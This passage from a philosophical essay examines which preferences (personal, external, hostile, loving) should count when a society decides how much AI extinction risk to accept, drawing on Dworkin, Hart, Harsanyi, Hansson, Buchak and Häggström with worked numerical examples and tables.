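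The two kinds of preference can also conflict within one person. Dworkin remarked in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that many people with a settled taste for pornography would strongly prefer their children not to share it. Ann is in a similar position if she wants a lower risk for Cara's sake than for her own.

Many external preferences are moral, such as the wish that nobody should use contraception. Others are kind. In one of Dworkin's examples, people who don't swim want their town to build a pool for those who do. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people well and enjoys their success, but enjoys the success of other white people more. His preference is external even though he bears nobody any ill will.

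Chang points out that Dworkin never said what counts as a "good". If satisfaction at someone else's fate were a good, a sadist's wish to see his victim suffer would be a personal preference, and Dworkin could no longer separate personal preferences from preferences about other people. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

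### The argument from equality

Dworkin thought utilitarianism attracts people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. Even someone who loses out under a utilitarian policy has had his wishes counted as much as anyone's. But if the total includes external preferences, meaning what people want for others, his chances of getting what he wants also depend on how much they respect or like him and his way of life. Dworkin argued that when those feelings decide the outcome, the government can no longer say it treated him as an equal. He concluded that the only defensible form of utilitarianism would count personal preferences and ignore external ones.

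This argument applies to kind preferences as well as hostile ones. Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine and two sick children. One is an orphan, who would benefit slightly more, and the other has a large family. If the hospital counts the relatives' wish for their child to recover, that child gets the dose. The orphan goes without it because fewer people love him, even though nobody wishes him harm.

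Governments would find Dworkin's rule hard to apply, because a vote doesn't reveal the voter's reasons. Dworkin also thought it useless to tell legislators to ignore their constituents' external preferences, since the constituents would vote them out. He turned to rights, which protect certain liberties even when a majority would restrict them. A liberty needs this protection if external preferences are likely to decide whether it is restricted, as they often do with unpopular speech or sexual choices. By contrast, Dworkin thought he had no right to drive up Lexington Avenue in New York. The city could make the street one-way simply because that was in the general interest.

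The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out an odd consequence of Dworkin's argument in his 1979 essay "Between Utility and Rights" (reprinted in the collection *Rights*, Nino 1992). People would lose their right to a liberty as prejudice against it faded, and they would have no such right against a tyrant who didn't claim to serve the general welfare. Dworkin had partly anticipated this. Hart acknowledges that Dworkin called the argument only one possible ground of rights and applied it only where governments justify their decisions by the general welfare.

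### Personal preferences that rest on external ones

A white man may want to spend his time only with other white people. This looks like a personal preference because it concerns his own life, but he would not have it without his prejudice. Dworkin called such preferences "parasitic" on external ones and excluded them too.

Chang thinks Dworkin's exclusion goes too far. Dworkin excluded even the preference of someone who wants less of a good so that other people can have more. If a government ignored that person's moral reasons, it would see his modest consumption as a mistake and have some reason to make him consume more. It would also have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, since it would ignore the satisfaction they get from acting on their convictions. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but loves pleasing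 an audience. They argue that under Dworkin's rule she should not be allowed to sing.

Chang presumes that Dworkin didn't intend such results, and proposes a narrower exclusion. Under it, the government should count preferences that come from people's moral beliefs about how to live their own lives, and ignore only those that come from beliefs about how others should live. For example, it should count a man's objection to seeing pornography in the street if he objects because of the kind of sexual life he wants for himself, but not his wish that nobody look at it in private. Dworkin was also willing to count objections to public displays, though apparently only because he thought personal taste and moral disapproval couldn't be separated.

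### Goodin's reasons for filtering

In the chapter on laundering preferences in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin distinguishes input filters from output filters. Input filters remove certain preferences before anyone adds up the rest, while output filters rule out certain policies, however many people want them. Most rights are output filters, and Goodin thinks they are not enough. A government that counts its citizens' wish to humiliate a minority has already shown that minority disrespect, even if a right then prevents it from acting on the wish.

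Goodin looks for reasons to filter preferences that don't impose an outside standard. Some resemble Harsanyi's correction of mistakes and his argument from goodwill. Others come from conflicts among a person's own preferences. For example, an addict may wish he didn't crave a drug, and a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying alive. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same.

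These reasons are much stronger for excluding preferences based on meddling or malice than for excluding those based on love. Few parents wish they cared less about their children. They might agree that officials should not favour their own families, but would have little reason to agree that nobody's concern for any child should count.

Goodin also believes that people filter their own preferences when they vote. People have a selfish reason to discount future benefits, because they may die before receiving them. Using mid-twentieth-century death rates, Goodin puts that discount at about 0.4% a year for a 40-year-old American and 2.15% for an Indian of the same age. Yet people vote for public projects that will bring few benefits until long after they are dead. Goodin thinks they do so because they consult their ethical preferences rather than their private ones in collective decisions.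 If he is right, many people asked how much AI risk society should accept will already have set their own interests aside. Dworkin's rule would discard the answers they gave as citizens and count those private interests instead.

### Does the filter treat people equally?

Dworkin called counting external preferences "a form of double counting". Hart replied that double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. He argued that if a swimmer and his non-swimming neighbour both want a pool, each has one preference, which is counted once. Ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", which fails to treat him as an equal. Hart's real-life example was the 1967 reform of England's law on homosexuality, in which the support of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive. He didn't see how the defeated side could complain that counting this support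 was unfair.

Hart considered hostile preferences separately. He expected Dworkin to say that a minority which loses its freedom because of other people's external preferences is being treated as inferior. But the loss may show only that the minority has too few supporters, and it can still try to persuade more people. A majority may think a practice sinful while regarding those who do it as equals, and may even want to ban it out of concern for them. If a preference is objectionable because of the contempt it expresses, the fault lies in its content, and being about other people is not in itself a reason to exclude it. The law professor C. Edwin Baker similarly would exclude external preferences that deny people's equal worth, but not all external preferences.

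Chang thinks Dworkin's slogan begs the question, since counting a preference about other people is double counting only if the preference shouldn't count. Hart's charge of undercounting is open to a similar reply, because it assumes that the preference should count.

Dworkin later wrote that he had used "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it. He restated the argument with the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of what they want and Jews less, just because of who they are. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. A utilitarian therefore has to believe that the Nazi's theory is false, and Dworkin argued that it would be inconsistent to also treat it as one more preference to satisfy.

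*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (*Utilitas*, 1994) doubts that there is any inconsistency. If the Nazi's preference won a utilitarian count, the justification for his policy would be utilitarian, which would undermine his own claim that his theory is true. Chang agrees that counting the preference isn't strictly contradictory. He objects instead that a utilitarian who counts political beliefs becomes partly a pollster, sacrificing some people's personal interests to theories he himself thinks false merely because they are popular.

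That is a good reason to ignore the Nazi, but it doesn't apply to love, since a father who wants his daughter to live isn't asserting any political theory. Chang therefore needs another reason to exclude affection, and argues that an observer committed to equal concern for everyone would not let nepotism or tribal loyalty influence public policy. This justifies excluding the preferences of the sick child's relatives, and of a father who would trade other children's safety for his daughter's, but not the wish that everybody survive, strangers as much as friends, because that wish favours nobody. Dworkin's rule excludes it too, though a concern for equality gives little reason to do so.

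A different objection appeals to respect for persons. Goodin draws on the philosopher Stanley Benn, who thought of a person as someone capable of having projects. On this view, respecting people means leaving them free, within limits, to form and pursue their own projects. Many of the projects that matter most to people are about others, such as raising a child or curing a disease. If someone has chosen such a project after reflection and without pressure, it seems to deserve as much respect as her wish for a longer life.

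The usual reply is that respecting someone's project means letting her pursue it, not making other people serve it. Chang draws roughly the same line. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg also eventually defended excluding moralistic preferences, arguing that laws based on them strip people of their autonomy. This reply is convincing against someone who wants to ban other people's books, but weaker against a mother who wants her child not to die, because the child wants the same thing and loses no freedom if her mother's wish counts.

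### When personal preferences do the harm

Removing external preferences doesn't stop a majority from sacrificing a minority for its own benefit. Hart's example is free speech, which people may want to suppress because it threatens their prosperity or security, even if they have no prejudice against the speakers. The gamble at a 40% risk raises the same problem, since Cara loses out even though the total includes only people's own expected years.

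Hart also doubted that equality explains what is wrong in such cases. He observed that the instructions "kill no one" and "kill everyone" both treat everybody alike. He thought some liberties were too precious to depend on numbers, even if only personal preferences were counted.

Dworkin's position was more cautious than his talk of a defensible utilitarianism suggests. Hart reports that Dworkin, in a later printing of his book, said his arguments against unrestricted utilitarianism were not arguments for a restricted one. Someone who wants society to add up self-regarding thresholds for AI risk therefore can't simply cite Dworkin in support, because he argued for leaving certain preferences out of the total without arguing that the total should determine how much risk to accept.

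In *Glosses on Dworkin*, Regan (1978) shows how rights could protect people without any distinction between personal and external preferences. In his reconstruction, a right gives extra weight to a particular preference. A universal right to one's own welfare would achieve nothing, because every preference would get the same extra weight, but a right to a minimum level of welfare would make a difference.

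Suppose everyone has a right to reach 80, and years before that age get triple weight. Ann is already 80. Ben is 40 and Cara is 5, and both would reach 80 without AI.

| | Change in expected years before 80 | Change in expected years after 80 | Total without the right | Total with triple weight before 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | +52 | +52 | +52 |
| Ben | −16 | +36 | +20 | −12 |
| Cara | −30 | +15 | −15 | −75 |
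| All three | −46 | +103 | +57 | −35 |

The extra weight turns a gain of 57 into a loss of 35, so the gamble at a 40% risk no longer goes ahead. The result depends on how much extra weight the right carries. With double weight, there would still be a gain of 11.

### What the rule would exclude from decisions about AI

Under Dworkin's rule, a government would record Ann's threshold as 92% and Cara's as 25%, whatever they felt about each other. It would not count a father's hope that AI will cure his son's illness or his fear that AI will kill his son. It would also ignore a doctor's wish to see malaria eradicated in countries she has never visited, and anyone's worry about strangers who had no say in the decision.

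Concern for future generations is an external preference when it is about the lives and opportunities of people not yet born. A wish for humanity to continue for its own sake isn't obviously about anybody's goods, but it would be excluded too, because the rule counts only what people want for their own enjoyment. A religious believer's conviction that nobody should create superintelligence would also have no weight, though Chang's version would count his wish not to live alongside it.

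The rule would also exclude a bitter man's wish that his neighbours be exposed to the risk. But it would count the preference of an investor who is willing to expose them to get rich. Like the law school applicant who wants less competition, the investor cares about his own prospects and has no feelings about the people who would bear the risk.

A parent's wishes are harder to classify. A mother may want to grow old in her daughter's company. This wish would count under Chang's filter because it is about her own life, but Dworkin might exclude it as parasitic on her love for her daughter. Her wish that her daughter outlive her would not count under either view.

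## The case for consent instead of a sum

Harsanyi and Dworkin disagreed with Hare about what the total should include, but some philosophers object to using a total at all. If only people's own years count, a gamble with a 40% risk gives Ann, Ben and Cara a combined gain of 57 years, but Cara loses 15. These philosophers think no total could justify her loss. They think anyone who exposes Cara to a risk of death owes her a reason she could accept, such as her own agreement or a benefit to her, and that other people's gains are not such a reason.

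Häggström opens his 2025 paper with a taxi ride. You are riding with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He points out three differences. The odds of a crash are known, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. With AI, the possible benefit is far greater than five minutes, and eight billion lives are at stake rather than four. The driver also at least asks for consent, whereas Altman had asked almost nobody.

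Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The need for permission doesn't depend on the size of the benefits, even though larger benefits seem to be a reason for less restraint. If the taxi were rushing one passenger to hospital, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, but the driver should still ask the others.

Häggström finds one precedent for risking all life on Earth. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but could not rule it out, and the test went ahead.

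### A right not to be exposed to risk

People can't be required to get permission for every risk they impose on others. Häggström himself would not object if the taxi driver suggested a manoeuvre with a one in a million trillion trillion chance of killing him. In 1974 the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* entry points out that if your right not to be killed ruled out every action that made your death more likely, nobody could drive in your town. Nozick saw a problem with the obvious solution of ignoring probabilities below some limit. Traditional theories of rights set no minimum size for harms that are certain, since they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

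The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can sometimes override this right. He illustrates it with a gas leak in a factory. One repairman could fix the leak immediately, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Adding up the risks favours sending the repairman, since the expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

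Everyone faces the same probability of death from AI, so the risk is not concentrated on one person in this way. Cara objects that she gets too little in return. Hansson considers several rules for when a return is large enough. It is not enough for a risk to benefit somebody else more than it harms the person exposed, because society could then sacrifice one person for another. But requiring that the person exposed benefit more than they are harmed is too strict, because it would forbid a stranger's driving, which endangers you and does you no good.

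Hansson's solution is to look at whole systems of risk. You gain from a system in which everybody may drive, even though each driver endangers you. You may also live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone else lives near the factory that makes yours. Hansson also requires fairness, because a system could benefit everyone while a lower class did all the dangerous work for very little. Under his final rule, people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person.

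The gamble at a 40% risk fails this test if we judge it by itself, because Cara loses 15 years. A defender might reply that she owes many of her 75 years to medicine and other risky technologies, so she would still be better off with AI and all of them than with none of them. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it needs a limit on what counts as one system, because otherwise almost any new danger could pass. Driving suggests such a limit. Drivers endanger one another to a roughly similar degree, but a few AI companies would endanger eight billion people who pose no comparable danger to them.

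### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. *Ex ante* contractualists base each complaint on the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while *ex post* contractualists base it on what happens to the person in the end. The table shows each complaint as years lost compared with the other choice.

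| | Ex ante: society takes a 40% risk | Ex ante: society refuses | Ex post: AI fails | Ex post: society refuses an AI that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 52 | 8 | 92 |
| Ben | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cara | 15 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

By this measure, Ann has the largest complaint, and it is against refusing. So giving up the sum doesn't automatically protect Cara. A contractualist who wants to protect her needs to say either that imposing a danger is worse than withholding a benefit, or that years lost are the wrong measure.

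The second answer has some appeal. Ann dies at 88 if society refuses the risk, whereas Cara dies at 5 if society accepts it and the AI fails. Most people would probably think Cara has the stronger complaint, even though Ann loses more years. Bostrom considers a similar idea, which he calls the "full cup" view: dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. He rejects it because extra years in old age now often bring illness and loneliness, whereas successful AI could restore health and youth. That is a good reason to think Ann would value another century, but it doesn't show that her claim to one is as strong as Cara's claim to grow up.

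Compensation might satisfy both of them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why society must compensate the victims of risky but useful activities. If a risk was worth taking for Ben beforehand, then on that view he seems to have no complaint when it turns out badly. But nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, so any payment would have to come before the launch or after a success.

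At a 40% risk, Cara would break even if success gave her 125 years instead of 100. Ben needs only 67 and Ann about 13, so the three need 205 years in total, and success would give them 300. If people could transfer years, Ann and Ben could give Cara enough to make the gamble worthwhile for her and still gain from it themselves. Years can't be transferred, but governments could give children priority for new treatments or a larger share of the wealth from AI. Whether that would be enough depends on what Cara and her parents would accept.

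Nozick thought that society may also owe something to people it stops from taking risks. For example, if it bars a man with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for the disadvantage. Ann would have a similar claim if a ban on AI deprived her of 52 expected years, though it is hard to see what could make up for that.

### Vetoes and majorities

Doctors need a patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can extend to projects that affect everyone, though he says it seems at first immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without consent. If each person has a veto, a single refusal stops the project. Häggström thinks vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made the world rich, and Hansson similarly warns of a "society of stalemates", in which anyone could stop a neighbour from driving a car or heating a house with coal. Without vetoes, some people bear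 a risk they never agreed to, and Hansson argued in 2006 that a procedure with no right to opt out should not be called informed consent.

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025. He adds that AI would disrupt work and transform society even if it never killed anyone, which is another reason to ask the public.

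In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 response to Bostrom and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Häggström set consent from "a solid majority" of the world's population as a minimum. He accused Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning consent. He also thought that if people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would dismiss the question rather than name even 1%.

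If everyone votes according to their own expected years, Ann and Ben form a two-thirds majority and approve any risk below 60%, the point at which Ben changes his mind. The sum allowed risks only up to 59%, so in this example a majority vote protects Cara slightly less than adding up years does.

Unlike a company's private decision, a vote gives every adult an equal say, and it would have stopped the 50% gamble that 999 people opposed and one supported. But a majority's consent doesn't mean that Cara has consented, and she is too young to vote. People who lose an ordinary election can also hope to win the next one, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

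Voting also doesn't settle which preferences should count. Ann might vote against the gamble because she loves Cara, and a misanthrope might vote for it because he hopes it will fail. Each has one vote however strongly they feel, so faint dislikes can't add up as they do in a sum of utilities. But a hostile vote still counts as much as any other. Häggström evidently wants concern for others to count, since he objects to Bostrom's analysis partly because it leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations.

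Voters who consent to the risk from one model have not consented to the risk from the next. If each new model carries an independent 2% risk, as in Häggström's warning, the combined probability passes Cara's 25% threshold at the 15th release. Voters would therefore need to set a limit for the whole series of models.

### Refusing AI also costs lives

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. In his analogy, a heart patient who puts off bypass surgery might live a few more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

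These deaths matter even when the risk from AI is fairly low. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in two years and seven months. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, a three-year delay that removed a 2% risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented, at least if we ignored people's ages and future generations. A veto takes no account of the deaths during a delay. Society would need everyone's consent to go ahead, but it could refuse without the consent of people like Ann, who never agreed to die at 88.

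But the surgery analogy also suggests that exposing people to a risk is different from letting them die. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably add ten years to his life. She certainly may not operate on Cara to save Ann. Hansson stresses that someone always takes, runs or imposes a risk, and that who does so matters morally. If an AI killed Cara, the people who launched it would be responsible for her death in a way that nobody would be if Ann died of heart disease.

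The contrast is weaker when a government bans AI than when a company decides not to build it, because a ban stops willing people from seeking a treatment that might save them. The multiple sclerosis patients who wanted natalizumab back could fairly say that withdrawing it harmed them, but their drug endangered nobody else. If one patient's cure required a process that might poison a whole town, the town could forbid it without being guilty of killing him. AI is a harder case, because the process might also cure everyone in the town.

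Imposing a danger therefore seems worse than failing to remove one, but it is not clear how much worse. At a 40% risk, Ann and Ben gain 72 expected years and Cara loses 15. Society should refuse if a year taken from Cara counts more than 4.8 times as much as a year given to Ann or Ben. Someone who reasons this way is still adding up gains and losses, but with different weights. Someone who says that no gain to others could justify imposing a risk on Cara has to explain why one person could veto a cure for cancer that carried a one in a billion risk.

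A more plausible view is that people have a right against substantial risks but not tiny ones. This would answer much of the objection that vetoes would stop most technology, since very few technologies have carried close to a 1% chance of killing everyone. A 10% risk of death would exceed any reasonable limit and the risk from a neighbour's driving would not, although Nozick was right that any exact limit would look arbitrary.

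A sum can also favour refusal, without any appeal to rights. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth against extinction. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner may prefer to do without AI that could replace all human labour if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. The result can reverse if the benefit people get from growing richer has no upper limit. The calculation doesn't include anyone's consent, so whether the planner protects Cara depends on assumptions like this one.

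### Choosing cautiously for other people

The whole world will never agree, so whoever decides about AI will decide for people who have not consented. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses such choices in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). In her example, one treatment will certainly shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The patient loses fewer years on average with the second, 1.8, but a cautious patient could reasonably choose the first. Thoma asks how a doctor should choose for the patient. The doctor could use any reasonable attitude to risk, follow a fixed standard for everyone, or choose as the patient would.

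The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that when you choose for someone else, you follow that person's attitude to risk if you know it and otherwise use the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice would help a little or do nothing. Buchak thinks you may choose heat for yourself but should choose ice for him if you don't know his attitude to risk. She thinks you should still choose ice after learning that most people would choose heat, if a sizeable minority would not. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) applies this approach to climate policy, giving more weight to the worse possible consequences but still some weight to the better ones.

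Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that, in Buchak's view, the most cautious reasonable person might give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. In Buchak's theory, a gamble that brings L₁ years of life with probability q and immediate death otherwise is worth r(q) × L₁ years, where the function r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Someone who cares only about expected years has r(q) = q. For the very cautious person, r(0.5) is 1/6 instead of 1/2.

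Buchak's figure gives the function's value only at 50%, but q raised to the power 2.585 is a simple curve through that point. Using this curve for Ann, Ben and Cara gives much lower thresholds.

| | Threshold from expected years | Threshold with the cautious default |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 92% | 62% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% |
| Cara | 25% | 11% |

Only Ann would now gain at a 40% risk, but all three would gain at 10%, so a government could tell each of them that even a very cautious person in their position would have accepted that risk. This is a substitute for consent, and Cara might still object that nobody asked her. The default also doesn't guarantee a low limit. The same curve lowers Bostrom's 97% threshold only to about 75%, because a chance of 1,400 years of life remains attractive even to someone this cautious.

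Thoma argues that Buchak has not adequately explained why the default should be cautious. Buchak thinks nobody could reasonably blame you for being too careful on their behalf, but Ann could well complain if too much care deprived her of a cure. Buchak has since compared a person's possible futures to different people, with the worst-off having the strongest claim. She developed the connection between taking risks for others and distributing benefits among them in a July 2026 talk (Buchak 2026). Thoma replied to the earlier version that, if the worst possible future has a special claim, it is unclear why that claim should disappear when we know the person is willing to gamble.

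Thoma thinks the case for following a person's own attitude to risk is much stronger when the person values safety for its own sake. A doctor who gambles with such a person's life deprives them of something even if all goes well. Other people may be cautious only because they want to live longer, and if a doctor takes a risk for them and it succeeds, they have got everything they wanted. If Cara values safety for its own sake, her dislike of gambling with her life would be part of her self-regarding preference, and society should not replace it with an average.

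Caution may also be the wrong default for people in desperate situations. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else, even one with a lower expected value. This is easiest to justify when all the person's options are bad. As Thoma explains the argument, the gamble must offer a chance of a minimally decent life that the person would otherwise lack. A patient with a year to live might meet this condition, but Cara, with 75 years ahead of her, would not. When they share a risk, society can't choose the riskier option for the patient and the safer one for Cara.

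The default is also difficult to apply to a group. For groups, Buchak imagines a chooser behind a "veil of ignorance" who, like Harsanyi's, has an equal chance of being anybody. Like Dworkin, she sets aside what people want for each other at this stage. Behind the veil, refusing AI is also a gamble, because the chooser might turn out to be Ann, who has only 8 years left. With the curve used in the table, refusing is worth about 21 years and going ahead at a 40% risk is worth about 27. The cautious chooser therefore goes ahead, though Ben and Cara would both refuse if they were equally cautious and knew who they were. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's method can even override a preference that all rational individuals share.

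Caution can even favor voluntary human extinction, according to an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that Mogensen describes. Humanity's survival is a gamble too, since the future could go terribly wrong, and with apparently reasonable numbers, a very cautious person who wanted to maximize total welfare would prefer extinction. Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't justify this preference, because such respect requires asking how good a gamble is for each person. That question makes no sense for people who will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way. A government could therefore use the cautious default on Cara's behalf, but not on behalf of grandchildren she may never have.

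## Is accepting a shared risk a preference about other people?

Ann wants to live longer, but she can do so only by taking a gamble that could kill Cara. Dworkin would ignore Ann's preferences about other people, and Harsanyi would at least ignore hostile ones. They would ignore her wish to gamble only if it is a preference about Cara.

A preference about other people is different from a preference that can be satisfied only if other people lose out. If two patients need the last dose of a medicine, each can recover only if the other goes without, but neither needs to have a preference about the other. Conversely, Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, repeats Derek Parfit's example of someone who meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes she will be cured. That hope is about another person, but nobody has to lose out for it to be satisfied.

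Most preferences put somebody at a disadvantage. Chang quotes Kaplow and Shavell's observation that a taste for music favours people born with musical talent, and a taste for novels favours people with literary talent. He would still count such tastes in full, because the advantage is a side effect of what listeners and readers want for themselves. Dworkin also assumed that people's personal preferences would compete for scarce resources. If society ignored every preference that disadvantaged somebody, it would have very few left to count.

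Ann's wish for more years is therefore personal by Dworkin's definition, even though the policy she supports includes a 40% chance of Cara's death. Dworkin sorted preferences by what people want from a policy, not by everything the policy would do. Ann wants the years, and she would want the gamble at least as much if Cara were safe.

If Ann would accept a 92% risk even when Cara's life is also at stake, she is giving Cara's survival no weight. That may be a serious moral failing, but indifference is the absence of a preference, so a filter that removes preferences about other people has nothing to remove.

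### Four tests and five people

Society could separate self-regarding preferences from the rest, or acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, in at least four ways. It could look at a preference's content, its motive, its effect on others, or whether the person would still have it in different circumstances.

The tests give different results for five people who would all accept a high risk. A dying patient hopes AI will find a cure. A mother wants a cure for her sick child. A founder of an AI company wants money and glory. A successionist believes AI minds would be better than human ones and wants them to replace humanity. A misanthrope would live longer if AI succeeded, but would also welcome human extinction.

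In the table, "yes" means that the person's main reason for accepting the risk passes the test.

| | Content: is it about the person's own life? | Motive: is it free of hostility? | Effect: is it harmless to others? | Counterfactual: would it disappear if the person had no stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mother | No | Yes | No | No |
| Founder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
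| Successionist | No | Yes | No | No |
| Misanthrope | No | No | No | No |

### Content

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a precise version of the content test, which Sobel discusses. Overvold held that the desires that bear on a person's own well-being are those whose object logically could not exist at a given time unless the person existed then too. Ann's wish to enjoy another year of life passes because she has to be alive that year to enjoy it, but the mother's wish for her child to recover fails because the recovery doesn't require her to exist.

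Clever wording can get around this rule. A man's desire that "my wife" be happy meets it, because he must exist to have a wife. Overvold therefore added that the person must want the outcome because of their own essential part in it. For mixed desires, Sobel suggests that someone sympathetic to Overvold could ask people how much more it matters to them that they cause or witness the event than that it happens at all.

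If the founder would be almost as pleased for a rival company to build the AI, most of his wish is about the world, and the content test excludes that part. If a rival's success would take away most of his pleasure, most of his wish is about himself, and that part counts. A wish for fame after his death would not count, because he would no longer exist when the fame came.

Sobel thinks Overvold's rule misclassifies some moral goals. A person's wish to do their duty can be fulfilled only if they exist, even when the duty is a painful sacrifice. Under the rule, an engineer who gave up her health to build a life-saving AI because she felt obliged to would therefore appear to be serving her own interests.

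### Motive

Two people can want the same thing to happen for different reasons. Barrett's example is a father who wants his daughter to win an award. He may want it for her sake or for his own, and the content of his desire is the same either way. In Barrett's terms, the "target" of a desire is the person for whose sake someone wants the thing. Barrett argues that something is good for you to the extent that you want it for your own sake.

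The mother probably wants her child to recover for the child's sake, but she may also want it for her own. The content test can't separate these wishes, which have different targets, because both are about the child's health. It can also mistake a wish for someone else's sake for a self-interested one. A grandmother might want ten more years only so that she can look after her grandson, which makes him the target of her wish even though it is about her own life.

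Barrett argues that people can have different targets even when they want something as an end in itself. If a friend's child is in danger, you may want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for nobody's sake in particular. Barrett therefore rejects the attempt to explain targets away by saying that the father wants the award only as a means to a warm glow of pride.

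The successionist's wish may not be directed at any particular person either. He may want AI to replace humanity for the sake of the AI minds, or because he thinks this would make the universe better. He does not want it for his own sake, so Barrett would not treat it as part of his welfare.

Harsanyi's 1982 rule also depends on motives, but it excludes only hostile ones. It therefore seems to count the successionist's wish for humanity to end fully, while ignoring the same wish in a misanthrope, who hates people. Harsanyi could reply that nobody who feels goodwill towards people could want them all to disappear. But he would then be judging the wish partly by its content, since the successionist may feel no malice.

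A rule that excludes preferences based on contempt might exclude those of some successionists. Chang describes the legal scholar Larry Alexander's distinction between preferences that are intrinsically immoral, such as biases based on a false belief that other people have less worth, and preferences that are immoral only because of the consequences of acting on them. A successionist who thinks human lives matter less than AI lives may have an intrinsically immoral preference. The rule is harder to apply to one who thinks human and AI lives matter equally but expects AI minds to be happier and more numerous.

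The successionist's accepted-risk threshold is also misleading. If AI kills everyone and survives, he gets what he wants, so he might accept a "risk" of 100%. Aggregating his threshold as if it showed a great willingness to gamble for the benefits of AI would misrepresent his preference.

### What people would want in other circumstances

The counterfactual test has two questions. Would the person take the gamble if nobody else were in danger? Would they still want society to take it if they had nothing to gain or lose themselves?

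The first question is of limited use because it doesn't show whom a person wants to benefit. The dying patient would gamble alone at any risk below 99%, and the mother might also risk her own life to cure her child.

We learn more by asking people about the same gamble both with and without others in it. Someone who cared only about herself would give the same threshold both times, because her own chances would be the same. The misanthrope would accept an 80% risk alone and a 95% risk if everyone else shared it. If Ann loves Cara, she might accept a 92% risk alone but only 40% if Cara shared it. These differences come from what they want for other people. A higher threshold need not mean hatred, since the mother's would also rise if her child could share the cure.

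The second question separates the five people more clearly. Suppose each of them learns that they will die tonight whatever society decides. The patient no longer has a reason to want the gamble, and neither does a founder who cares only about money and fame during his lifetime. The mother, the successionist and the misanthrope still want it.

The question also identifies preferences that are neither moral nor self-interested. Sobel points out that people can care about the success of their country, religion or team apart from any benefit to themselves. A patriot who wants her country to develop superintelligence first might still want this on her deathbed. If she wishes other countries no harm, Harsanyi's 1982 rule would count her preference, but Dworkin's rule would exclude it.

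### The founder's fortune

The founder may seem a worse person than the mother, but his wish passes every test except the one based on effects. Bostrom notes that people directly involved in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, though he doesn't examine that question in his paper.

A large fortune can change the total considerably. Suppose the founder has the same lifespans as Ben, 40 years without AI and 100 with it, but his wealth would make each of the 100 years twice as good. If years are weighted by their quality, as Bostrom does, the founder's threshold is 80%, compared with Ben's 60%. If he takes Ben's place at a 60% risk, he gains the equivalent of 40 years, Ann gains 32 and Cara loses 35. The total rises from −3 to +37, so the gamble goes ahead.

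Harsanyi would not let 100 people's dislike of Cara bring about this gamble, but both his rule and Dworkin's would let one founder's desire for a fortune bring it about. Society could refuse to count the founder's extra gains, but it would need a reason that didn't also apply to a woman in chronic pain whose years would become twice as good. Her numbers would be the same as his, and her gain would endanger Cara just as much.

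### Discounting gains that endanger others

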